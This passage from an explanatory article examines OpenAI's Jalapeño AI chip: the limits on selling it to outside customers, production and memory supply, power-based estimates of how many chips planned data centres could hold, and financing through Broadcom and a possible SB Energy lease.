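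Outside customers would also limit how freely OpenAI could change the chip. At present, if OpenAI removes a feature from the next generation, its own engineers rewrite the affected kernels. With 50 outside customers, it would have to warn them all, give them time to adapt and perhaps keep the old feature for years. OpenAI had no older software to support when it designed its first chip, and a wider rollout would gradually take away that freedom.

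Selling the chips would require more than renting them out. Jalapeño comes as part of a system that fills two adjacent racks, one with ordinary server processors and the other with 128 Jalapeños and the switches that connect them. OpenAI can join 16 of these systems into a network of 2,048 chips. A buyer would need space, cooling and trained staff, and somebody would have to supply spare parts. Broadcom or Celestica, which worked on the boards and racks, might take on some of that work, but neither has announced that it will.

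### Production and the first deployments

OpenAI needs many more Jalapeño chips before it can offer them widely. It expected a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027, and Shan and colleagues expect the largest deliveries towards the end of 2027. They think the chip's HBM4 memory probably comes from Samsung, and OpenAI has to compete for the supply with two much larger buyers, Nvidia and AMD.

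A data centre's power gives a rough idea of how many chips it can hold. Shan and colleagues put the two-rack system at about 160 kilowatts, so each chip accounts for:

160 kW ÷ 128 = 1.25 kW

That is well above the chip's own rating of 700 watts because it includes the server processors, switches and other equipment. Shan and colleagues describe 100 megawatts as OpenAI's next goal. Before cooling, that would be enough for:

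100,000 kW ÷ 1.25 kW = 80,000 chips

If cooling and electrical losses added 20%, the number would fall to about 67,000. The same calculation gives an idea of OpenAI's larger plans:

| Power | What it refers to | Chips before cooling | Chips with 20% for cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | OpenAI's next goal | 80,000 | 67,000 |
| 300 MW | A data centre under discussion in December 2026 | 240,000 | 200,000 |
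| 1.3 GW | Tan's minimum for 2027 | 1.04 million | 870,000 |
| 10 GW | OpenAI's aim for its own chips by 2029 | 8 million | 6.7 million |

The last row is only illustrative, because later generations will make up much of the 10 gigawatts and may use more power per chip. Still, by 2029 OpenAI wants about 100 times the capacity that its next goal would provide. If it can fill that capacity with its own work, Ho's "good long time" could last until the end of the decade.

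In June, Tan expected deployments in 2027 to exceed 1.3 gigawatts, according to Inc. Russia. That is hard to reconcile with the slower schedule that Shan and colleagues describe. For both to be right, most of those million or so chips would have to arrive and start work in the last months of the year. Companies often install hardware later than planned, because the building, power supply and chips all have to be ready at once. Tan also had an interest in a high forecast, since Broadcom sells the chips.

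Financing could also slow the rollout. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI planned to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips from Broadcom but had not settled how to pay for them. Ho said the terms would depend on the size of the order. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, had arranged a way to finance such projects.

CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* cites a 1 December report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeños in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, was discussing loans of several billion dollars at interest rates in the high teens. At 18%, a $3 billion loan would cost $540 million a year in interest, or about $2,250 for each of 240,000 chips, whether or not the chips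 were busy.

The SB Energy project would be a hosting arrangement, in which OpenAI would lease the building for its own chips. The Information reported that OpenAI was discussing other projects too. With less than a month left in the year, neither OpenAI nor its partners had announced that Jalapeño was serving customers. OpenAI could still meet its target with a small first installation. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI planned to collect reliability data with data-centre partners until January 2027, so the earliest systems may be partly a trial.

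OpenAI might first have Jalapeños to spare when the next generation arrives. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI and Broadcom plan to introduce that generation in 2028 and a new one every year after. If OpenAI is still short of power then, it will want to use its electricity for the newer, more efficient chips. A cloud company with spare power could take the older ones and rent them to customers who mainly want a low price. By then OpenAI would also have more mature software and several years of experience running the chip.
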